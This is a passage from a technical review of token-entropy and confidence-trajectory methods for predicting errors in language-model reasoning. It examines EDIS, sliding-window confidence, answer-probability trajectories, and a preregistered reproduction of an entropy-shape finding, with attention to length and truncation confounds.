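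Ding and colleagues also use the rise to decide where to restart a faulty solution. Their method finds the entropy peak, moves back to the sharpest rise in the five tokens before it, and regenerates the text from a nearby break, such as the end of a sentence. The baseline regenerates text from random points, ten times per block of the solution. Adding one guided revision per block raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 72.6% to 77.6%. This is indirect evidence that sharp rises occur near mistakes, but the guided version makes eleven attempts per block instead of ten, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that the rise marks the cause of an error.

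*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) also compares next-token distributions, but between whole steps of a solution. It averages the distributions within each numbered step and measures the divergence between one step's average and the next. Each average covers many positions, so common words and symbols appear in both, and the divergence reflects more than the difference between two adjacent tokens.

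They found that Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence separated right from wrong solutions more clearly than Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) did. This may be partly because KL divergence has no upper limit. They add $10^{-7}$ to every probability, so a token with all the probability in one step and almost none in the next contributes about 16 nats, whereas JSD can't exceed 0.69. On the easiest third of a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the KL divergence between steps was about 4 to 6 nats in Qwen2.5-7B's right solutions and 6 to 10 in its wrong ones.

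The pattern didn't extend to medicine. Simple classifiers trained on features of these divergences reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82 on competition mathematics but only 0.58 to 0.63 on medical exam questions, where the curves for right and wrong answers nearly coincided. Solution length could explain part of the result in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B solved 60% of the competition problems when its solution had at most six steps and 31% when it had eleven or more, and the longer solutions also had more volatile divergences.

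When both distributions describe the same position, a large JSD does indicate earlier uncertainty. *Focus on the Core* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the words over several rounds, predicting each masked word repeatedly. If the predictions match the true conditional probabilities, the average JSD between two rounds at one position can't exceed half the entropy of the earlier prediction. A position with an entropy of 0.1 nats would have an average JSD of at most 0.05. Because of this bound, JSD between rounds is partly a measure of entropy. The confident steps in the egg example, which predicted different positions, had entropies of 0.11 and 0.15 nats and a JSD of 0.69.

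A left-to-right model's distributions can be compared across steps if the question stays fixed while the reasoning grows. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the probabilities a model gives to the possible final answers change during a chain of reasoning, in sixteen open-weight models and on four benchmarks. It distinguishes between exploring several answers, revising an answer, and committing to one, which can't be done from the entropy curve alone. The analysis takes a lot of compute, and the paper leaves better error prediction to future work.

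Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, do this with less computation for multiple-choice questions. They cut the finished reasoning after each step, append "Final Answer:", and record the model's probabilities for the options. This generates no new text and usually takes fewer than ten extra passes through the model. The ordinary trace doesn't contain these probabilities, so the method needs more than black-box access to a finished answer.

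They then compared several summaries of the path on MMLU, a set of questions on 57 academic subjects:

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the whole output | 0.540 | 0.498 |
| Share of steps at which the final answer leads | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| How early the last step favouring another option comes | 0.705 | 0.769 |
| Average probability of the final answer | 0.752 | 0.821 |
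| The same average, with more weight on later steps | 0.759 | 0.823 |

Nearly all of the improvement over output entropy comes from measuring uncertainty over the answer options instead of the next word. The timing of the last switch, the score in the table that depends most directly on change, does no better than the share of steps, which ignores order. Weighting later steps more heavily adds 0.007 for Qwen and 0.002 for Llama.

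Yu and colleagues interpret the gain from weighting as evidence that the structure of the path matters. Their weights are $e^{\beta i/T}$ for step $i$ of $T$, so a large $\beta$ puts almost all the weight on the last steps. With six steps and $\beta=10$, the final step gets about 81% of the weight. For Llama, the AUROC levelled off at a $\beta$ of around 5 to 10, which suggests that the probability of the chosen option at the end of the reasoning predicts errors about as well as the whole path.

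## Trace studies: the shape of the entropy curve during reasoning

Entropy avoids the saturation that affects JSD, so several studies treat the token entropies of one trace as a curve and test whether its spikes, dips or slope predict errors better than its average does. The main difficulty is that wrong answers are often longer than right ones, and many features of a curve change with its length.

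### How EDIS measures instability

*EDIS* defines the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score from two counts and a variance. A burst is a rise in entropy of more than $\tau_b$ over $w$ steps, and a rebound is a step whose entropy exceeds the lowest earlier entropy by more than $\tau_r$:

$$S_{\text{burst}}=\sum_{t=1}^{n-w}\mathbf{1}[H_{t+w}-H_t>\tau_b],\qquad S_{\text{rebound}}=\sum_{t=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[H_t-\min_{j<t}H_j>\tau_r\big]$$

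Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score averages the two counts and multiplies the result by one plus the variance of the entropies:

$$\text{EDIS}=\tfrac12\,(S_{\text{burst}}+S_{\text{rebound}})\,(1+\text{Var}(H))$$

A low score means a stable answer. The thresholds are $\tau_b=1.36$ and $\tau_r=1.33$, but the paper gives no value for $w$. With $w=2$, an invented ten-token answer works out as follows:

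| Step | Entropy (nats) | Rise above the lowest earlier entropy | Rise over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1.20 | – |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −1.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.45 (rebound) | 1.45 (burst) |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 (rebound) | 2.00 (burst) |
| 9 | 1.70 | 1.70 (rebound) | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.90 |

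Two bursts and three rebounds average 2.5. The variance is 0.57, so EDIS is 2.5 × 1.57 ≈ 3.9.

The paper describes a rebound as a V-shaped pattern, in which the model becomes confident and then loses its confidence, but the formula is less specific. Once any token has an entropy of 0.01 nats or less, the lowest earlier entropy stays between 0 and 0.01, and every later token above about 1.34 nats counts as a rebound. About half the tokens in Wang and colleagues' data had entropies below 0.01 nats, so such a token should usually appear within the first few steps. After that, the rebound count is almost exactly a count of high-entropy tokens. In the example, four tokens exceed 1.33 nats, and all but the first token in the sequence count as rebounds, because the first has no earlier token to compare with. Shuffling the ten values at random would give 3.2 rebounds on average.

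The burst count depends more on order, but it uses only the entropies at the two ends of the window. The paper describes a burst as a steady rise over consecutive tokens, but in the example a single jump from 0.10 to 1.50 counts as one. Every burst ends on a token above 1.36 nats, so there can't be more bursts than there are such tokens. After the first near-zero entropy, the average of the two counts therefore lies roughly between half the number of high-entropy tokens and the full number. Reordering the steps can change this average by a factor of about two at most, and the variance does not depend on order.

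### Choosing the most stable answers

The main experiments used 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, plus every problem in two competition benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24. For each problem, a model generated up to 128 answers, and the researchers kept the eight with the lowest EDIS. They averaged the results over three temperatures.

| Model | Average accuracy of eight unfiltered answers | Average accuracy of the eight most stable of 128 |
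|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.8% | 62.2% |

The paper's introduction presents the first row as the result across all three models. Averaging the rows gives a smaller rise, from 43.2% to 59.5%.

The gain is only 3.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already the most accurate model. The other models may have gained more because they sometimes wrote garbled text, and discarding garbled answers is easier than finding a mistake in a fluent solution. The paper's example of a wrong answer contains word fragments and Thai characters, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 44% at a temperature of 0.2 to about 23% at 1.0. Among that model's most stable answers, a lower score no longer meant a better answer. Its single most stable answer out of 128 was right 54.1% of the time, slightly less often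 than its eight most stable answers on average.

A second experiment compared EDIS with mean entropy and with self-certainty, a measure that Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define as the average divergence of the next-token distributions from a uniform one. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, it is

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

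Self-certainty, a static score, is zero when every token is equally likely at every step. The steps of the three-token answer have values of 2.08, 0.51 and 1.24, which average 1.28. The inner sum weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the many unlikely tokens dominate it, and an exact value requires the full distribution. Kang, Zhao and Song found that picking the answer with the highest self-certainty was less accurate on mathematics than taking a majority vote among the same number of answers.

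The comparison took a vote among Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers to each problem, weighting each answer by its score. With the largest pools of answers, the EDIS-weighted vote was right on 60.6% of problems, compared with 51.7% for self-certainty, 50.9% for mean entropy and 46.2% for an unweighted vote. The paper gives the size of these pools as 16. But its appendix reports different accuracies for the voting methods at a pool size of 1, where every method would have to return the same answer, so the actual sizes are probably multiples of eight.

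The weights also differ in how strongly they favor the best-scoring answers. For EDIS and mean entropy the weight is $1/(\text{score}+0.1)$, and for self-certainty it is the score itself. In the paper's example, a right answer has an EDIS score of 7.9 and a wrong one has 110.8, so the right answer gets 14 times the weight. The same two answers have mean entropies of 0.16 and 0.57, so weighting by mean entropy gives the right answer only 2.6 times the weight. The EDIS vote therefore comes closer to picking the few best-scoring answers, which may explain part of its lead. The lead over mean entropy shrank to 2.2 points at a temperature of 1.0, and on AMC23 the EDIS vote (55.8%) did worse than the unweighted one (57.5%).

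EDIS can be computed from a single trace, but both experiments use it to choose among many. They show that it can rank answers to the same question, but not how well it would flag a single answer. To flag single answers, a developer needs a threshold that holds across questions.

### Scoring one answer, and the effect of length

*EDIS* also tests its score on individual answers, pooling 26,356 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B across the four benchmarks and three temperatures. EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91.1% were right, compared with 61.0% of the tenth with the lowest mean entropy. The difference is large, but when answers are pooled, a score can do well by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones.

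The larger concern is that EDIS tends to grow with length, because the formula adds up events without dividing by the number of tokens. Joining ten copies of the ten-token example leaves the mean, maximum and variance unchanged, but produces 20 bursts and 39 rebounds and raises EDIS from 3.9 to 46.4. If wrong solutions are longer, they will tend to have higher EDIS even if their entropy behaves no differently from step to step.

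The paper's appendices count how often the entropy changed by more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens, without controlling for length. Right answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49 such changes and wrong ones 82, a ratio of 1.7. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct the averages were 37 and 134, a ratio of 3.6. The finding that the ratio stayed between 1.9 and 2.7 throughout a training run also comes from raw spike counts. In *U-Space* (2026), which pooled three other models, the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Length differences of that size could produce the same ratios even if right and wrong answers had equal numbers of spikes per token.

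A larger ratio between the two example answers doesn't mean better discrimination, though an appendix also presents their 14-fold difference in EDIS as better separation than their 3.6-fold difference in mean entropy. Squaring the mean entropy would raise its ratio to about 13 without changing how it ranks any two answers.

Length is a strong predictor on its own. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length as the confidence signal for eight models and obtained AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and up to 0.965 on AMC problems. These figures make length the obvious baseline for EDIS, but they don't prove that length would beat EDIS in the EDIS test, which used different models and samples. However, length transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than the one used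 for fitting.

Dividing the counts by length would help but might not remove the confound, because entropy per token can also rise with length. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared correct answers to the same problem and found that the longer ones had a mean entropy 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the shortest. EDIS would therefore penalise a long correct answer for both its extra tokens and its higher entropy. *STRIDE* (2026) found that the high-entropy tokens shared by correct and incorrect solutions appeared about equally often in both, which is another reason to doubt that counting such tokens detects faulty reasoning.

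### The least confident window and the end of a trace

Fu and colleagues reduce the influence of single spikes by averaging over long stretches of text. Their confidence measure is the average surprisal of the $k$ most likely tokens at a step:

$$C_t=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_{t,j}$$

With $k=4$, $C_t$ is 3.46 at the first step of the three-token answer and 1.90 at the second. $C_t$ is high when the model is sure, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities and so a high surprisal. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, the average of $C_t$ over the answer would be self-certainty plus a constant, but a small $k$ makes $C_t$ usable with black-box access. The method averages $C_t$ over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It can score a trace by its lowest window, the lowest tenth of its windows, or the end of the trace.

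Fu and colleagues also tested selection from a pool, as the main EDIS experiments did. They drew 512 answers per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence at the end of the trace, and took a weighted vote among them. On HMMT 2025, a set of hard competition problems, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% with ordinary majority voting to 83.9%. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.9% to 88.9%, which they attribute to wrong answers given with high confidence. Keeping 90% of the answers was safer but rarely improved on majority voting by more than one percentage point.

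The lowest window is an extreme value, so it depends on length, as a peak does. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) measured this effect in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered each of 500 problems 16 times. Its AUROCs compare only answers to the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, with shorter answers ranked as more reliable | 0.715 | 0.636 |
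| Lowest window confidence after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the length and kept only the remainder. That remainder was no better than chance on either benchmark. The estimates are imprecise, especially on MATH500 (95% interval 0.372 to 0.607), where only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers. Many answers were also shorter than one window, so their lowest window was the same as their mean.

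A further test measured the same answers at different lengths, so differences between answers can't explain the result. Extending the measured part of a MATH500 answer from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the confidence of its least confident window by 0.74 on average, but by only 0.15 when the tokens' confidence values were shuffled. Confidence evidently drifts slowly enough that averaging over 2,048 neighbouring tokens doesn't remove the drift, and a longer answer has more time to reach a low point. The order of the steps therefore affects this score, but through a drift that also occurs in correct answers.

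After the correction, confidence still fluctuated more rapidly from token to token in wrong answers, and a score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, slightly better than chance. This gives some support to the idea behind EDIS, but combining the score with length didn't raise the AUROC above that of length alone.

These results come from one small model, and Fu and colleagues tested larger ones on harder problems. In *ParaTempo*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They ran the version that stops generating an answer once its window confidence drops too low, with 16 answers per problem. On AIME 2026, its two settings solved 68.3% and 65.0% of problems, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote and 72.3% for a single answer. Part of the shortfall may come from using only 16 answers, because Fu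 and colleagues use 16 complete answers just to set the stopping threshold.

### Slopes and mined patterns

A curve can also be described by its overall trend. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, recorded greedy answers from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They summarised each uncertainty curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how well a straight line fits it. Entropy generally fell during an answer, but less steeply in wrong answers. *ERR+* (2026) found a similar difference in running averages of entropy. Right answers had straighter curves than wrong ones in Llama-3.1-8B, but the opposite was true in the models trained to reason.

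A classifier trained on these features had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.52 to 0.80 on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. Some features need access to the model's weights, but features of a single curve, such as token entropy, reached 0.78. Self-certainty, which needs no training, ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 across both datasets, so its usefulness for a single answer varied greatly between models. The classifier uses both the level and the shape of the curves, so its lead doesn't show how much the slope adds. A slope per token would also depend on length, since a fall of 0.3 nats is a slope of −0.003 over 100 tokens and −0.001 over 300.

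Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, search for patterns instead of choosing them in advance. They divide an answer into steps, such as sentences, and average the probabilities of the tokens in each one. They then describe the resulting series in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity changes over time. One such statement is that confidence always stays above a threshold $\mu$, and another is that it eventually exceeds $\mu$. Each has a robustness, the margin by which it is true or false:

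$$\rho_{\text{always}}=\min_t(s_t-\mu),\qquad \rho_{\text{eventually}}=\max_t(s_t-\mu)$$

Here $s_t$ is the confidence of step $t$, not a surprisal. For confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90 and a threshold of 0.80, the first statement fails by 0.10 and the second holds by 0.15. Applied to a whole answer, both are static scores. The order of the steps matters for other templates, such as those that require high confidence in the last few steps or no sharp drop between neighbouring steps.

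The method starts from 14 templates, fits their thresholds to answers known to be right or wrong, and combines the most useful templates into longer formulas. A sigmoid function converts each robustness score into a probability that the answer is right, and a small network adjusts the thresholds for each question. Mao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. With Qwen3-8B on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, its calibration error was 0.035, compared with 0.200 for average token confidence and 0.223 for agreement among several answers. On mathematics questions with the same model, its error was 0.109, worse than the 0.091 for agreement among answers.

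But the patterns separated right from wrong answers only weakly. The best AUROC across different numbers of templates was 0.617, with a Brier score of 0.234, not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Because the method learns from labelled answers to the same kind of question, the fairest baseline would be average token confidence recalibrated on the same labels.

Patterns of failure transferred better between tasks than patterns of success. Mao and colleagues took patterns from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and applied them to CLadder with Qwen3-8B. The calibration error was 0.258 with both kinds of pattern and 0.084 with failure patterns alone. Patterns from CLadder itself gave an error of 0.057, even without adjusting the thresholds to each question.

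### Token entropy and the stability of the answer

EDIS treats a spike in token entropy as a sign that the reasoning is going wrong. If so, high entropy might also indicate that the model is about to change its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on recent competition problems, using 16 answers per problem. After every 500 tokens, they appended a prompt for the final answer and recorded the probability of each candidate answer. They called an answer stable if the leading candidate stayed the same for the next five checks, or 2,500 tokens.

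| Signal | Rank correlation with stability | AUROC for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy since the last check | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity since the last check | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Concentration of the candidate probabilities | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The two token-level signals barely predicted whether the answer would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues explain that these signals mostly reflect local choices of wording, so a model can write fluently while switching between answers, or be uncertain about phrasing when its answer is settled.

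This result conflicts more with the interpretation of EDIS than with its AUROC, because the target is stability, not correctness. A model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as stable, and one that is about to correct a mistake counts as unstable. The signals are also averages over 500 tokens, which could hide the spikes that EDIS counts. The candidate probabilities also have an advantage, because the same checks define both the signal and the target. Still, the result is evidence that uncertainty about the next token and uncertainty about the answer can change independently during reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures uncertainty about the answer by sampling final answers after each reasoning step and computing their entropy.

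## A preregistered reproduction of the entropy-shape finding

Zhao's *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* samples five short continuations after every reasoning step, so it is not a single-generation method. It uses only about 1,500 tokens per question, including about 235 for the main answer. It is relevant here because, like EDIS, it claims that the shape of an uncertainty curve predicts errors, and an independent researcher has tested Zhao's claim under a preregistered plan.

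### The protocol and the original result

The model first writes one chain of reasoning at a temperature of 0.1, with a limit of 512 tokens. A program splits the chain into steps at markers such as "Step 2:". From the end of each step, the model continues the text five times at a temperature of 0.7, for at most 150 tokens each time. The program reads a final answer from each continuation. The entropy after step $k$, $H_k$, is calculated from the share of continuations that give each answer.

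A chain is monotone if $H_{k+1}\le H_k+0.01$ at every step. The violation count is the number of steps that break this condition, and the total drop is the first entropy minus the last. For example:

| After step | Five sampled answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 12, 18, 18, 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 18, 18, 18 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 12, 12, 18, 18, 18 | 0.67 |
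| 5 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0 |

The total drop is 1.05 nats, and the rise at step 4 is the only violation of monotonicity. Zhao describes a monotone chain as one whose entropy decreases at every step, but a flat curve also satisfies the formula. If all five continuations agree at every step, the chain counts as monotone with a total drop of zero.

The first test used 300 GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the 221 monotone chains, 68.8% were right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79, a gap of 21.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 34.3). The Spearman rank correlation between the total drop in entropy and correctness was only −0.059. Zhao concludes that it matters whether entropy falls at every step, not how far it falls in total.

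Later runs also had a gap: 11.5 points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 33.3 points on MATH-500. The result for the total drop comes only from the first run, which looks unusual. Its accuracy was 63.0%, while the same model solved about 89.5% of the full test set. Accuracy on a random sample of 300 should usually fall within four points of the full figure, so the two runs probably differed in more than the choice of problems, perhaps in how the program read answers. Three more runs of 300 problems with different random seeds had gaps of only 5.2 to 13.8 points.

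### The registered tests

Cochran (2026) registered five hypotheses and their success criteria before running the main experiments for *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. This prevents a researcher from choosing criteria to suit the results. The shape claim would pass if the 95% interval for the accuracy gap was above zero on both benchmarks for Qwen, the model in the original study. The claim about the total drop would pass if its correlation with correctness was between −0.10 and 0.10 and much weaker than the shape effect.

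The reproduction covers four models on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets. Its protocol differs from Zhao's in seven ways. Cochran sampled the chain at a temperature of 0.7, allowed 600 tokens, split the text at blank lines and capped each chain at eight steps. The inference software and the rule for reading MATH-500 answers also differ. Cochran scored the majority answer among the last five continuations, whereas Zhao seems to have scored the chain's own answer.

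| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Monotone chains | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 56.3% | +9.6 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 50.5% | 14.6% | +27.5 | +0.414 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.6% | 69.3% | +20.7 | +0.030 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5% | 30.2% | +7.5 | +0.163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 51.1% | +21.9 | +0.126 |
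| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30.9% | 15.7% | +21.9 | +0.370 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 34.0% | 1.3% | +48.9 | +0.459 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 23.4% | 0.6% | +10.0 | +0.379 |

The shape finding replicated for Qwen, with gaps close to the original 11.5 and 33.3 points. The gaps for Mistral and Llama were also significantly above zero. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, monotonicity still predicted correctness after adjusting for the number of entropy measurements in the chain.

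The claim about the total drop held for Qwen on GSM8K, the only combination for which Zhao reported it, and failed clearly on MATH-500. The curve's starting point may explain the difference. On an easy problem the continuations often agree from the first step, so the entropy starts low and a right answer can have a total drop of zero. On a hard benchmark few curves start that low, so the drop depends mostly on whether the continuations agree by the end.

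A related claim, that the number of rises predicts errors more reliably than their size, held up better. Among non-monotone chains, the size of the largest rise had little or no correlation with correctness (−0.144 to +0.028), while the number of rises correlated negatively with correctness in all eight pairs (−0.108 to −0.338).

The fourth model was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains were monotone. The interval for its MATH-500 gap runs from −26 to +78 points, so this result provides almost no evidence about the effect.

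Sampling noise could make monotone chains this rare. Suppose that at every step of a chain, each continuation has an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another. The model's uncertainty never changes, but the entropy of five samples rises from one measurement to the next about a third of the time. The chain has a 38% chance of being monotone with three measurements, 9% with five and 0.4% with nine. Mistral's GSM8K chains had a median of three measurements, and the distilled model's chains had eight or nine. A chain whose continuations all agree is monotone at any length, so whether a chain is monotone also depends on how uncertain the model is and how many steps the chain has.

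Two runs of Qwen on MATH-500 with different token limits agreed on whether the chain was monotone for 83.3% of problems. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because about 85% of the chains in each run were non-monotone. Of the problems with a monotone chain in one run, only about two in five had one in the other. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the chains.

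Zhao's robustness check on the tolerance of 0.01 doesn't address this noise. The gap was the same for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats because five answers can produce only seven entropy values, which differ by at least 0.105 nats. Cochran recommends varying the number of samples instead. Zhao did so in the first run, and the gap stayed between 21 and 23 points with three, five or ten samples.

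One preregistered hypothesis was that a small classifier using the violation count and the final agreement among answers would let through fewer wrong answers than monotonicity alone. In the first analysis, the classifier accepted more answers than the baseline and showed no clear benefit. When both accepted the same number of answers, the share of wrong answers among those accepted was lower with the classifier, by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 15.5 on MATH-500 for Qwen. This equal-coverage comparison was planned, but Cochran chose the tie-breaking rule after seeing the first result. Six other planned analyses, including repeated seeds and a comparison of segmentation rules, have not been run.

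### The end of the curve

In an exploratory analysis, Cochran compared the shape measures with the entropy at the last step alone. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model and benchmark | Monotone or not | Violation count | Final entropy | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 | 0.517 |
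| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

Final entropy has a higher AUROC than monotonicity in all eight pairs, but AUROC penalizes yes-or-no measures because they can't rank the answers within each group. Only 17 of the distilled model's 1,319 chains on GSM8K were monotone, so monotonicity's AUROC there could not have exceeded 0.519 even if all 17 had been right. The violation count is a fairer comparison, and final entropy beats it in seven pairs by AUROC and in six by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is closer to the original study's measure.

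This fits what Yu and colleagues saw in multiple-choice questions, where giving more weight to early steps lowered Llama's AUROC on all four benchmarks.

If the end of the chain matters most, stopping early should lose much of the signal. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap. In the reproduction, the same two changes recovered 50% for Qwen on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. Only Mistral on GSM8K exceeded 76%, and its median chain had two changes in total.

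Entropy can also fall while the model moves away from the right answer. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.6 to 0.9, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats. The entropy curve can also fail to show a change in the model's answer, such as the switch from 12 to 18 that *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* gives as an example.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez et al., 2026) correlated a model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, with the surprisal of the right answer within each trace. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to gain probability as entropy falls. On GSM8K, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 before instruction tuning and 0.76 after it. An R1-distilled model averaged 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on algebra problems from MATH, so on the harder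 problems it usually became more certain as the right answer became less likely.

This doesn't directly contradict the distilled model's AUROC of 0.786 on MATH-500, which compares the ends of different traces rather than following entropy within a trace. But the token limits make that AUROC hard to interpret.

### Truncated chains

With the 600-token limit, 36.0% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains stopped before the model had finished. With the original 512-token limit, the share in Cochran's set-up was 45.0%. Zhao doesn't report a rate.

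Truncation probably didn't cause the failed result for the total drop. It could have, because an unfinished chain tends to have a high final entropy and therefore a small drop, and long chains are more common on problems that the model gets wrong. Cochran tested this by repeating the Qwen run on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which reduced truncation to 3.2%. The correlation became stronger, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.57.

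Truncation also changes what the final entropy measures. When a chain is complete, a continuation often returns nothing, and the program uses the entropy from the previous step instead. In a sample of 100 chains whose full text was retained, this happened for 65 of the 67 complete chains and none of the 33 truncated ones. The last measurement therefore usually comes before the model states its answer in complete chains, and at the point of interruption in truncated ones. How much this affects the AUROC is unknown.

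Cochran attributes the distilled model's 34% accuracy on GSM8K to the 600-token limit, but in a sample of 50 problems, no more than 18% of its chains exceeded that limit, too few to explain such a low score. The 150-token limit on continuations may matter more. On GSM8K, the program takes the last number in a continuation as the answer, so it records an intermediate result if the limit cuts the model off before it finishes. Several unfinished continuations could easily give different numbers, which would produce both high entropy and a wrong label. This may partly explain the final entropy's AUROC of 0.812.

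Truncation can also distort scores computed from token probabilities, as it probably did in Chen and colleagues' tests with a 128-token limit. In Mallappa's study, 17.7% of the MATH500 chains reached a limit of 8,192 tokens. The accuracy figures count these chains as wrong, but the AUROCs exclude them. Grünefeld and colleagues removed about 10% of the responses from two reasoning models because those responses never reached a final answer. Removing unfinished responses avoids mislabelling them, but the results then apply only to responses that finish.

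Extra length also dilutes averages. *U-Space* confirmed this by adding filler to the reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. Average surprisal and average entropy moved towards the filler's values, while a score based on only the first scored token barely changed.

### Where one step ends

The prompt in the reproduction asked for each reasoning step on its own line, but the program split the output at blank lines. Qwen usually put blank lines between steps, but Mistral often did not. The program required at least two steps with readable answers, so it excluded 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K problems and only 1.7% of Qwen's. The retained Mistral chains had a median of 2 steps when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line. A chain with fewer measurements is more likely to be monotone, so Cochran warns against comparing the share of monotone chains between models.

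The cap of eight steps caused a different problem because any text beyond it became part of the last step. About half of Qwen's MATH-500 chains had at least eight blank-line sections. One measurement could therefore cover a single calculation in one chain and most of the solution in another.

Perplexity, mean entropy and EDIS avoid this problem because they use individual tokens, whose boundaries the model's tokenizer fixes. The problem remains for scores that group tokens into steps, including the sentence averages that Mao and colleagues use and the step distributions that Freja and colleagues compare. *TRACES* (2026) describes several ways to divide reasoning, such as by sentence, by paragraph or with special markers, and finds no agreed definition of a step. *Believe Your Model* (2026) compared several rules for dividing text to compute a confidence score and chose paragraphs. Splitting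 at high-entropy tokens had made the steps so short that the researchers added a minimum length of 200 tokens.

### Labels from the same samples

The correctness label in the reproduction depends on the same five continuations as the final entropy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. The majority answer is then right 88% of the time when all five samples agree and 60% of the time when they split three to two. The entropy of the samples therefore predicts the label, even though the model's underlying uncertainty is the same in both cases. It would not predict whether a separately generated answer was right, because that probability is 60% either way. The effect reverses when the wrong answer is more common, so the overall bias depends on the mix of questions.

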